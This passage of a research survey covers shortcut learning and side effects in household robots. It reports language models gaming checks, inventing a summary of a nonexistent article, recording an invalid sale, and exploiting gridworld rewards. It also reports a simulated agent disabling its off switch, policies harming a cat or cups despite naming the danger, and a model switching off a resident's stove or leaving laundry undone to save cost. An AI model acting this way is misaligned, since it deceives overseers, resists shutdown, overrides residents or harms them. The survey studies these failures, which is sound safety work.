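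Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, adds a second network during training that tries to identify the task from the image features alone. Training improves this network's guesses while adjusting the vision part of the policy to make guessing harder. Because the visual signs of the task keep changing, the instruction becomes more reliable than the images for identifying it. With both cues present, scrubbing raised success in the mismatched trials to 92.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for SmolVLA-V1, and neither policy followed the cue.

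It worked less well on π0.5. In simulation, the policy from one of three training runs still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and average success with the usual pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The experiments also involved only two tasks at a time. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by its success in the mismatched trials, which a developer can set up only after identifying the misleading cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) instead shapes the policy's internal predictions to depend more on how the task progresses than on how the scene looks. It reports smaller drops in performance when the camera, lighting or background changes.

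### A tie, not a higher score

Shortcut learning has a different cause from reward hacking. Training favoured sweeping the eight objects into the drawer because that scored higher than putting them away. The policy that follows the lamp has no such advantage over the one that follows the instruction. If both give the operator's recorded actions a probability of 0.9, for example, both have an imitation error of −log 0.9, or about 0.105. Neither policy is maximizing any measure of a well-laid table, and there is nothing in the recordings to distinguish them. Training may produce the policy that follows the lamp because the lamp is easier to learn.

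When two policies fit the recordings equally well, the problem is easier to fix than a reward that favours a shortcut. Suppose the developer adds ten recordings of someone laying the table by lamplight, and the policy that follows the lamp gives those actions a probability of 0.05. Its average error rises to about 0.37, while the error of the policy that follows the instruction stays at 0.105, so training now favours the second policy. More training on a faulty reward, by contrast, would only strengthen the exploit.

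But the developer first has to think of the lamp as a possible shortcut. This kind of shortcut is harder to notice than reward hacking, which at least produces a suspiciously good score. The policy looks normal until the resident asks for something at an unusual time of day.

### How a false success becomes a lesson

Robots increasingly generate their own training data because recording people is slow. Suppose a robot leans a plate against the dishwasher rack without seating it properly. The gripper has opened in the right place and the arm has moved away, so the robot's automatic check records a success. The plate slips later, during the wash, when no camera is recording. The attempt still goes into the training set as an example of how to load a plate, and training makes the next version of the policy more likely to repeat those movements.

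Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured how many such errors a developer could find afterwards. A simulated two-armed robot either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the friction and the objects' positions so that some attempts failed, then kept only the attempts that the robot's own check had accepted, which left 500 for each task. According to the simulator, 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the insertions had actually failed. These rates are high because Bedi set out to produce failures, so they don't estimate how often a home robot's check is wrong.

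Bedi then trained two kinds of detector to find the false successes. One used the speeds of the arms' joints, and the other used the object's position and size in the final camera image. On test attempts that the detectors had not trained on, they caught:

| Task | Joint data | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

If the insertion results held for all 500 attempts, the joint detector would miss about 56 of the 159 false successes and keep about 278 of the 341 real ones, so 17% of the resulting training set would be failures. The camera detector would miss about 10 false successes and keep about 338 real ones, reducing the share of failures to 3%.

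The joint figures are probably too optimistic. Bedi added no sensor noise, and the speeds in the cube task differed by about one part in a thousand, which would be too small for a real robot's sensors to detect reliably. The vision task was also easy, since the camera had to find an object of known colour in a clean simulated scene. A leaning plate behind other plates would be much harder to see.

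Discarding attempts that fail a check also brings back a kind of reward, because the policy learns to pass the check even though no one has written a reward function. Suppose half of a robot's attempts clear the table properly, 10% put everything in the drawer and 40% visibly fail. The check rejects every visible failure and accepts every drawer attempt, but it accepts only 80% of the proper ones because a candle or a fruit bowl sometimes causes a false rejection. If the next policy copies the accepted attempts in proportion, the share of drawer attempts rises from 10% to 20%. After ten rounds of collecting, checking and copying, it reaches about 65%.

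The people who run these checks may work outside the company that built the model. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, October 2026) announced a service that lets outside developers upload their own data and adapt the company's models. A false success in a customer's recordings could then teach the model a mistake that its original training had avoided.

### Practice after copying

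A policy that only imitates can't be expected to outperform its demonstrations, and its small errors can accumulate into situations that no demonstrator ever recorded. Several companies therefore add reinforcement learning. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe Physical Intelligence's method, Recap. The robot first learns from demonstrations, then practises the chore while an expert sometimes takes over to correct it. People judge the attempts on several measures of quality, which the company combines into one label, success or failure. The reward at each step is

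- −1 while the attempt continues,
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt,
- a large negative number at the end of a failed one.

So the robot does best by succeeding quickly. A single label at the end, however, doesn't identify which of thousands of movements helped. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't insert a portafilter, the handled basket of an espresso machine, because it gripped the handle at the wrong angle much earlier. Recap deals with this by training a second network, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain before success. It then calculates the advantage of a stretch of movement:

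advantage = rewards during the stretch + value afterwards − value before.

Suppose the value is −50 when the robot reaches for the handle, meaning about 50 steps remain. A good grip takes 10 steps and leaves 30 to go, so its advantage is −10 − 30 + 50 = +10. A crooked grip also takes 10 steps but leaves 55 to go, so its advantage is −15. Recap labels each movement positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task and negative otherwise, except that it always labels the expert's corrections positive. The policy learns to reproduce each movement given its label. When the robot works, the software gives the policy the positive label so that it produces movements of that kind.

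Practice more than doubled the robots' successful completions per hour on espresso-making and varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

Recap also reintroduces a proxy, which combines the raters' verdict with the time taken. Wiping the whole table might take 3,000 steps, and wiping only the part that raters can see might take 1,200. If the raters accept both, the rewards are −3,000 and −1,200, and the value function will learn that the partial wipe is better. Success rates and completions per hour, the two measures that Amin and colleagues report, would both look excellent.

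Using human raters and starting from demonstrations instead of random movements give some protection against shortcuts. A good rule for what counts as success can help a lot. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues placed a t-shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and they counted every such fold as a failure. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. But their ordinary t-shirt task required only a folded item stacked in the right corner of the table within 200 seconds. Practice can remove a fault that raters look for, but it doesn't train the robot to avoid faults they ignore.

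Human labelling is expensive, and Amin and colleagues suggest automating it to improve the system. A learned reward model could replace the human labellers, but such models tend to reward the right action on the wrong object. Reinforcement learning is also becoming more common. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) applied it to movements that are hard to learn from demonstrations alone, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, predicts that robot training will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. If that is right, having no reward will protect a robot from shortcuts only during the imitation stage.

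### What "tidy up" leaves out

A robot that copies movements well still has to identify which movements the resident is asking for. In many robots, a vision-language model acts as the planner that does this, according to the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, Figure puts "tidy the living room" near the top of the list of jobs people would give a home robot.

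A planner can interpret an instruction to tidy up too literally. If "tidy" means only that nothing lies on the floor, putting the toys, a plate of toast and the cat's blanket into one basket satisfies the instruction. Language models have some advantage over hand-written rules because they have learned from a vast amount of text that people don't keep toast with toys.

General knowledge helps less when an instruction is ambiguous. A half-built Lego castle on the rug might be clutter, or it might be a child's project for the weekend. Putting it away and leaving it out could both count as "tidy", and only the family knows which is right. The planner can guess, leave the castle alone or ask them. A planner trained or checked on how empty the floor looks will score higher if it puts the castle in the basket.

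Two studies from 2026 examined whether language models choose actions that score well over actions that people want. Neither tested a robot.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. Several of these environments give the agent an observed reward and keep a hidden score for what the designers intended. In Boat Race, the agent earns rewards for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow and got a hidden score of 12.7, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4.

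The prompts did not tell the models what the goal was, so a poor score could reflect a bad guess rather than a preference for easy points. That makes the test a fair analogy for telling a robot to "tidy up" without further explanation. When Çağatan and Zhao told another version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which was still less than half of what the Thinking version had scored without being told the goal.

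Good scores could also be misleading. In a test of whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for an object to collect. Similarly, a robot might leave the Lego castle alone only because it doesn't recognize the castle as a set of movable objects, and then put it in the basket once its vision improves.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the observed reward. In Boat Race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22 by going back and forth, while their hidden scores ended near zero. The models found the easy points so early that they never tried a full lap. In another environment, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut.

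Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight more realistic text settings. In one, a model had to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The automatic check mostly tested whether every task had an answer in the right format, and models sometimes invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested exploited the rules in most settings. These models, which include Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now old, so their individual rates of exploitation are weak evidence about a planner that a company would install today.

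Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training used coding and mathematics problems, so a planner trained to complete household chores might show its largest increase on those chores, though nobody has measured this.

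Telling the models not to exploit a particular weakness substantially reduced the behaviour, as did giving them a way to stop when they couldn't complete the task, but neither eliminated it. A home robot's planner could have a similar option to stop and report that it left the castle on the rug because it couldn't determine where the castle belonged. This option will help little if the robot's training then counts the unfinished room as a failure.

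## Penalties for damage and disturbance that the task does not mention

An instruction also leaves out most of what the resident wants the robot not to touch. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a delivery and loses 0.01 points per second. The straight route takes 10 seconds and earns 0.90 points but breaks a vase, while the route around the vase takes 14 seconds and earns 0.86. The objective has no penalty for breaking the vase, so training favours the straight route.

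An engineer can subtract a point for a broken vase, but the robot may then knock over a floor lamp, short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. No engineer can list everything breakable in a home they have never visited, and the robot may damage anything left off the list if doing so saves time. But many side effects are similar across chores. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is mopping or delivering laundry, so one general penalty might cover many chores.

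### Charging for states the robot can no longer reach

A robot can put a moved chair back, but it can't mend a broken vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a penalty on this difference. It needs a baseline state *b*, such as the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. For every possible state *x* of the room, a program works out how easily the robot could get there from its current state *s*. This reachability, *R*(*s*, *x*), is 1 if the robot is already there, falls as the number of steps grows, and is 0 if the robot can never get there. The program does the same from the baseline and averages the losses over all *N* states:

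*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

The robot's reward at each step becomes *r* − β*d*, where β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Suppose the robot can stand in five places and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes ten states. For simplicity, let reachability be 1 for any state the robot can get to and 0 otherwise. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all ten states, because it can still break the vase. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only five, so *d* is 5/10 = 0.5. If β is 1 and the robot incurs the penalty once, the straight route earns 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and the detour still earns 0.86. The detour earns more whenever β is above 0.08.

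The penalty doesn't forbid irreversible acts. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. By the same arithmetic, the penalty for breaking one egg is 0.5β, so a robot that earns 1 point for the omelette will break the egg if β is below 2. The egg differs from the vase only in the reward at stake, because the robot would lose the whole point by sparing the egg but only 0.04 points by sparing the vase.

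Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that grows with the damage, because a simpler measure they tested gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. In this small example, their penalty does grow, but each additional broken vase adds less. With two vases there are 20 states. Breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable, and breaking the second makes a further quarter unreachable. With ten vases, breaking the last one adds only about a thousandth to the penalty. The penalty is also the same for an heirloom as for a jam jar. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most, but someone would have to supply those weights.

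The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is practical only in gridworlds, small simulated floors divided into squares. With thirty objects that could each be in ten places, there are already 10³⁰ states.

### Charging for changes in what the robot could do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoided comparing all those states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of other goals and charges it for changing how well it could achieve them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the new reward as

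*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *R* is the task reward, *n* is the number of other goals, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the reward the robot could expect on goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then pursues that goal as well as possible. A larger λ makes the robot more cautious.

For the step at which the robot meets the vase, the values might be:

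| Other goal | Do nothing | Step around the vase | Step through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Stand at the window | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Shut the cupboard | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average change | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.01 for stepping around and 0.16 for stepping through. Ignoring the small penalties for the other steps, the detour scores 0.85 and the straight route 0.74.

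The other goals don't have to include anything the resident cares about. In the 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a small gridworld. They take this as evidence that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase or decrease together, as when spilled paint makes every goal that involves a clean floor harder to achieve. The penalty seems less likely to protect things with mainly sentimental value. A scratch across an antique table wouldn't change what the robot can do, so the penalty would be close to zero.

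The formula also penalizes gains in ability, which is why it penalizes getting closer to the window. Turner and colleagues were thinking of a robot that disables its own off switch, which makes it better able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. In their test, the version that penalized only losses disabled the switch, while the version that penalized both gains and losses let itself be switched off. But the latter planned with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error also disabled the switch, unless λ was so high that it would never finish any task.

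That limit on λ follows from the 2019 form of the penalty, which divides the total change in the robot's ability to achieve the other goals by its total ability to achieve them. Reaching the goal ended the attempt and reduced that ability to zero, so the fraction was 1. A robot that earned 1 point for finishing therefore received 1 − λ, which made finishing worse than never finishing when λ was above 1.

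### Compared with what?

Both penalties compare the robot's effects with a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can make the robot behave worse than it would with no penalty.

The simplest baseline is the state of the room when the robot started, but this also penalises the robot for changes that residents make. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the robot can no longer reach any state in which it exists, so a robot penalised for losing access to states takes the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8, while robots using this baseline scored 0 with either penalty. A home robot with the same baseline would have a reason to stop residents from eating their food.

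Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had never acted removes that incentive, because the resident would have eaten the cake anyway. However, it can give the robot a reason to undo its own work. In a second test, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the penalty treated it as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact. The robot collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A kitchen robot with the same penalty might take a roast out of the oven in time and then put it back to burn.

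Turner and colleagues' solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalised once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing its work. With this baseline, both penalties prevented all the bad behaviour in the restaurant and vase tests and kept the robot from pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck. The comparison has to include later effects, though, or a robot could place a vase on the belt and receive no penalty when the vase breaks two steps later.

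Doing nothing must also be safe, and often it isn't. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. A similar problem arises for a home robot carrying a full saucepan if doing nothing means its arms go limp.

### When the chore is supposed to change things

Relative reachability also penalizes cleaning, because cleaning is irreversible. If the vase in the ten-state example is replaced with a jam stain, wiping it off makes half the reachable states unreachable, since the robot cannot put the same stain back. The penalty is therefore 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase. A task reward for removing the stain can still outweigh this penalty. But if the resident asked only for the plates to be cleared, the penalty discourages the robot from wiping up a spill it finds under them.

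Some damage can't be avoided. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a robot that pushes a box over a rug may dirty the rug. If there is no other route, somebody has to decide whether moving the box is worth dirtying the rug. Under a general penalty, that decision depends on the value of λ or β, which the resident never sees.

### Larger simulated worlds

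*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The program earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns already on the grid aren't part of the task. Disturbing one cell can set off changes that spread. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells differ from how they would have developed without the program.

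In 2020, Turner and colleagues trained programs here with attainable utility preservation and only one extra goal, which came from a small network that had learned to summarize the screen in a single number. Compared with the same training method without a penalty, the results were:

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
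| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, caution sometimes came with more reward, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning. A cruder penalty on every changed cell protected the green patterns better in some of the static worlds, but where new cells kept appearing, the program usually earned no reward under it. At five times the default value of λ, the program became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

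These results showed that the method can work beyond a few dozen states. But they are six years old, testing used the same grids as training, and a grid of cells has none of the camera and grasping problems of a kitchen. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method by adjusting λ during operation and allowing other scores in place of the *Q* values. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though presumably only those that someone can define and detect.

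### Reading wishes from how the home was left

These penalties treat wanted and unwanted changes alike. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to distinguish the two by inferring people's preferences from the existing state of the room. If people have lived around a vase and it is still whole, they have probably taken care not to break it.

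Suppose a vase stands in a hallway. It has a 90% chance of surviving each day if the family doesn't care about it, and a 99.9% chance if they do. The chance that it is still whole after 30 days is 4% if they don't care and 97% if they do. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely, and found the vase whole after 30 days, should be about 96% sure that the family cares.

Shah and colleagues' method does this for many possible wishes at once. It describes what a person wants by a set of weights θ on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. The probability of finding the room in state *s*₀ is

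*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *p*(past, *s*₀ | θ),

where the sum runs over every sequence of events that could have led to *s*₀. The method chooses the weights that make *s*₀ most probable and adds them to a multiple of the stated reward. Shah and colleagues tried it in small gridworlds against three alternatives:

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred wishes |
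|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Replace the train's battery without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's usual route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

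In the second test, the robot penalized for any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery test, both penalties counted the used battery as damage. The method that inferred wishes inferred that someone wanted the train to run, because one battery was already gone and the train was still running.

The failure in the last row follows from the hallway calculation. A vase on a shelf that nobody passes will survive whether or not the residents care about it, so the robot learns nothing about their preferences from finding it intact. Yet a robot may well go where residents seldom do, such as behind the television to dust.

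The method can also mistake neglect for preference. If a family has stepped around a Lego castle for a week, a robot can infer that the castle is probably there on purpose, but it could wrongly infer the same about laundry left on the floor for a week. Even in the battery test, the method inferred that the person disliked batteries, because using one up to run the train had left the room in nearly the same state as wanting fewer batteries would have.

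It also required hand-chosen features and a complete model of how the room changes. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned networks and reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot of a body performing it. Inferring a family's wishes from one look at its living room is much harder.

### Knowing about a hazard and stopping for it

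Large models may already take harm to cats and vases into account without a special penalty. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with LBJ-Bench, a set of 91 hazardous and 12 safe tabletop scenes in simulation. The hazards come from safety standards and insurance surveys, and each hazardous instruction has three rewritten versions. Carrying out a hazardous instruction always causes the harm, so the only safe response is to stop. In one scene, for example, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door.

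Twelve of the tested systems were vision-language models that look at camera images and choose from a short list of movements. Chang and colleagues also showed each model the same scene and asked whether following the instruction would be risky. Some of the results, as percentages of the hazardous instructions, were:

| Model | Called it risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
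|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% |
| Average of all twelve | 87% | 27% | 37% |

GPT-6 Astra identified the danger to the cat when asked, then planned to keep clear of the cat, closed the door and hit it.

Perception errors explain little of this. Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 harmful episodes by the short comments the models wrote as they worked. In 49%, the comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In 26%, they correctly mentioned one but showed no sign of recognizing a danger, and in 16%, they noted a danger but the model went ahead anyway. Only 9% involved a mistake about what was there, such as taking a lit burner to be off. The models wrote each comment after choosing their movements, so a comment that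 omits a cat is only indirect evidence that the cat played no part in the choice. But telling the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37% to 30%, which suggests that some of them needed the reminder.

The harmful episodes count as shortcuts in the broad sense, but they aren't evidence that the models look for easier methods, because these scenes offer no careful method that the models could have used instead. The harm occurred because the models followed an incomplete instruction literally.

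LBJ-Bench can't simulate heat or breakage, so it counts reaching a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, as harm. The eight vision-language-action policies tested almost never held back to avoid harm, and most caused little of it only because they could rarely do the task. Training three of them further on demonstrations without hazards made them more capable and more harmful. π0.5's harm rate rose from 19% to 35%.

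In *RedVLA* (April 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks that a robot could complete safely. They placed a hazard, such as a knife or a fragile object, where a policy's arm was likely to meet it, and moved it up to ten times until the arm did something unsafe. Across six policies, the average rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 65% for OpenVLA, the weakest, to 95.5% for π0.5. The hazards were placed to provoke failures, so these rates don't measure how often failures would occur in an ordinary kitchen.

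Many of the unsafe attempts would have passed a check that looked only at task completion. In one group of scenes, π0.5 completed the task 85% of the time and behaved unsafely 96% of the time, so at least 81% of attempts were both successful and unsafe. In other scenes, the policies reached for the hazardous object and rarely finished the task, which looks more like a failure to recognize the right object. Real robot arms running π0 and π0.5 also behaved unsafely. They succeeded at three simple tasks more than 90% of the time, but when Zhang and colleagues laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path, the arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

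Knocking over a cup on the way to a bowl is a real instance of the vase problem, but the cause is probably different from the one in the 2016 example. These policies learned mainly by copying, so no reward for speed led them to hit the cups. More likely, they repeated a familiar movement in a scene where it was no longer safe. Zhang and colleagues also built a separate runtime filter that stops the robot when the policy's internal signals suggest danger. It cut unsafe behaviour from 91% to 31% on tasks like those it had trained on, and from 98% to 47% on new ones.

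### Robots that interfere too much

A robot that looks after a home can also do harm by intervening. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study from November, gave six models a robot, house cameras and control of devices such as the stove and the water main. Its 20 tasks include sets that start with the same alert but need different responses. For example, a smoke alarm might mean a burning pan, a resident frying dinner or a faulty sensor.

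The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. Across all six models, 42 of the 122 failed attempts included a forbidden action, and 16 lacked a required intervention. Astra switched off the stove about half a second after the alarm, before taking any pictures, both when the pan was on fire and when a resident was cooking. About 15 seconds later, it identified the person who was cooking. In the task where a pan was overheating, the oil took 170 seconds to catch fire, so there was usually time to look first.

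Astra turned off the stove when the smoke alarm sounded, before it had looked, so poor perception wasn't the cause. It's also hard to call this a shortcut, because it was a reasonable precaution and many residents would forgive a cold dinner more readily than a fire. HomeLoop counts both as failures.

ElMallah and colleagues then ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B in ten more homes. It passed 73 of 174 combinations of home and task, or 42%, compared with the 60% expected from its results on the same tasks in the original house. A scripted program had completed all 174, so every combination was possible. Gemma had not interfered with the resident's cooking in the original house, but it switched off the stove during cooking in seven of the eight new homes where they tested this. A test in a single home can therefore make a robot look less intrusive than it is.

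Gemma could also be too passive. It made one of the 20 emergency calls it should have made in the original house, and it left the water running every time there was a real leak. A penalty that never applies to doing nothing could make this worse. Attainable utility preservation penalizes any large change from what would otherwise happen, and stopping a flood is a large change. Relative reachability has an advantage here because it penalizes only losses.

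HomeLoop's clearest example of a shortcut came from a test in which ElMallah and colleagues showed the models the price of each action, which they normally hid. With the prices visible, Astra passed 10 tasks instead of 12. In one task, the robot was supposed to move laundry from a finished dryer to a basket. Astra did this in both runs with the prices hidden. With the prices visible, it left the laundry in the drum and sent the resident a message instead, which it described as "the best inexpensive option". This is one attempt by one model, but the robot could clearly do the chore and chose a cheaper action. A penalty for disturbing the home also counts against acting, and a robot can avoid it by leaving the chore undone.

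## Robots that treat the stated objective as uncertain

Adding a penalty for disturbing the home leaves the stated objective itself unchanged. In another approach, the robot treats the objective, whether a reward function or an instruction, as evidence of what someone wants, much as a new cleaner would treat "clear the table". Because this evidence is incomplete, the robot can stay unsure, act cautiously and look for more. It can ask when an instruction is ambiguous, and use the state of the home as another clue.

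### Trusting a reward only where someone tested it

An engineer usually writes a reward function, watches what a robot does with it in a test setting, and adjusts it until the behaviour looks right. The finished reward is good evidence of what the engineer wants in situations that came up in testing, but poor evidence of what they want in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea by assuming that a designer is more likely to choose a reward function if it leads to truly good behaviour in the test setting.

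Suppose a list of weights *w* says how much each feature of the robot's behaviour matters, such as the time it takes or the area of rug it wets. The designer wrote the weights *w̃*, and a robot following them in the test setting produces the average features *φ̃*. The probability that *w* is what the designer really wants is then

*P*(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(β *w*·*φ̃*) / *Z*(*w*).

*P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* before the robot received the reward function. The product *w*·*φ̃* is the value of the tested behaviour if *w* is correct, and β is higher for a more skilled designer. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward function the designer could have written, so weights don't become more probable just because they give all behaviour a high value.

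For example, suppose an engineer is testing a mopping robot in a flat with tiled floors and a doormat, and chooses a reward function that sends the robot around the doormat over one that sends it straight across. Going around is worth 3 whether or not residents mind a wet doormat. Going across is worth 0 if they mind and 4 if they don't, because it's faster. With β at 1, the engineer would choose the first reward function with probability e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 0.95 if residents mind and e³/(e³ + e⁴) = 0.27 if they don't. A robot that started with even odds should now be 78% sure that they mind.

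The robot then goes to a home with a silk rug. The test flat had no rug, so the engineer would have chosen the same reward function whether or not silk rugs matter. The robot therefore has no reason to change its initial estimate of how likely rugs are to matter, even if the reward function gives them a weight of zero.

A robot can be uncertain about its reward and still act carelessly. If it maximizes the average over all plausible rewards, it acts as if that average were its only reward. Suppose crossing the rug gains 1 point if the rug is washable and loses 20 if it isn't, and there is a 2% chance that it isn't. Crossing is worth 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 points on average, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. A robot that planned this way would go around the rug.

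"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the reward favoured dirt over grass. On the test map, 5% of the squares were lava, which the designer had forgotten. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava far less often than one that followed the reward literally, and it avoided lava reliably when it had direct indicators of terrain type. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and no lava indicator. It still avoided lava when the reward was based directly on those numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The robot that used inverse reward design faced a harder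 inference, because it had to find weights on the original numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels.

Another version had two sensors that always agreed on the designer's map. On the test map, they disagreed about lava, where one sensor's readings matched a target and the other's matched grass. The literal robot could go to the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on. The same reasoning could protect against the drawer shortcut. If an empty tabletop always coincided with dishes in the dishwasher during testing, the robot can't tell which of the two the designer cared about. Planning for the worst case, it would try to achieve both, and putting the dishes in a drawer would achieve only one.

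But this works only if the robot behaved as intended in the tests. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states the assumption that the designer picks a reward that approximately optimizes the true one in the training environment. If the robot was already using the drawer in the test kitchen and nobody noticed, the method will treat using the drawer as something the designer wanted.

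A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good things it hasn't seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. In a home full of objects that weren't in the test flat, it might do very little. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key.

### A goal that only the resident knows

An assistance game makes this kind of communication part of the problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward,

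*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ),

where *s* is the state of the home, *a*ᴴ is the person's action, *a*ᴿ is the robot's action and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these as it watches the person act. Both players try to maximize the expected sum of the shared reward.

In this game, the robot gains nothing by making a dirty table look clean, because its reward depends on what the resident wants and not on what a camera records. Both players also have a reason to communicate, so the person may do better with a less efficient but more informative demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone,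 the person would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot might conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second.

### Why asking can be the best move

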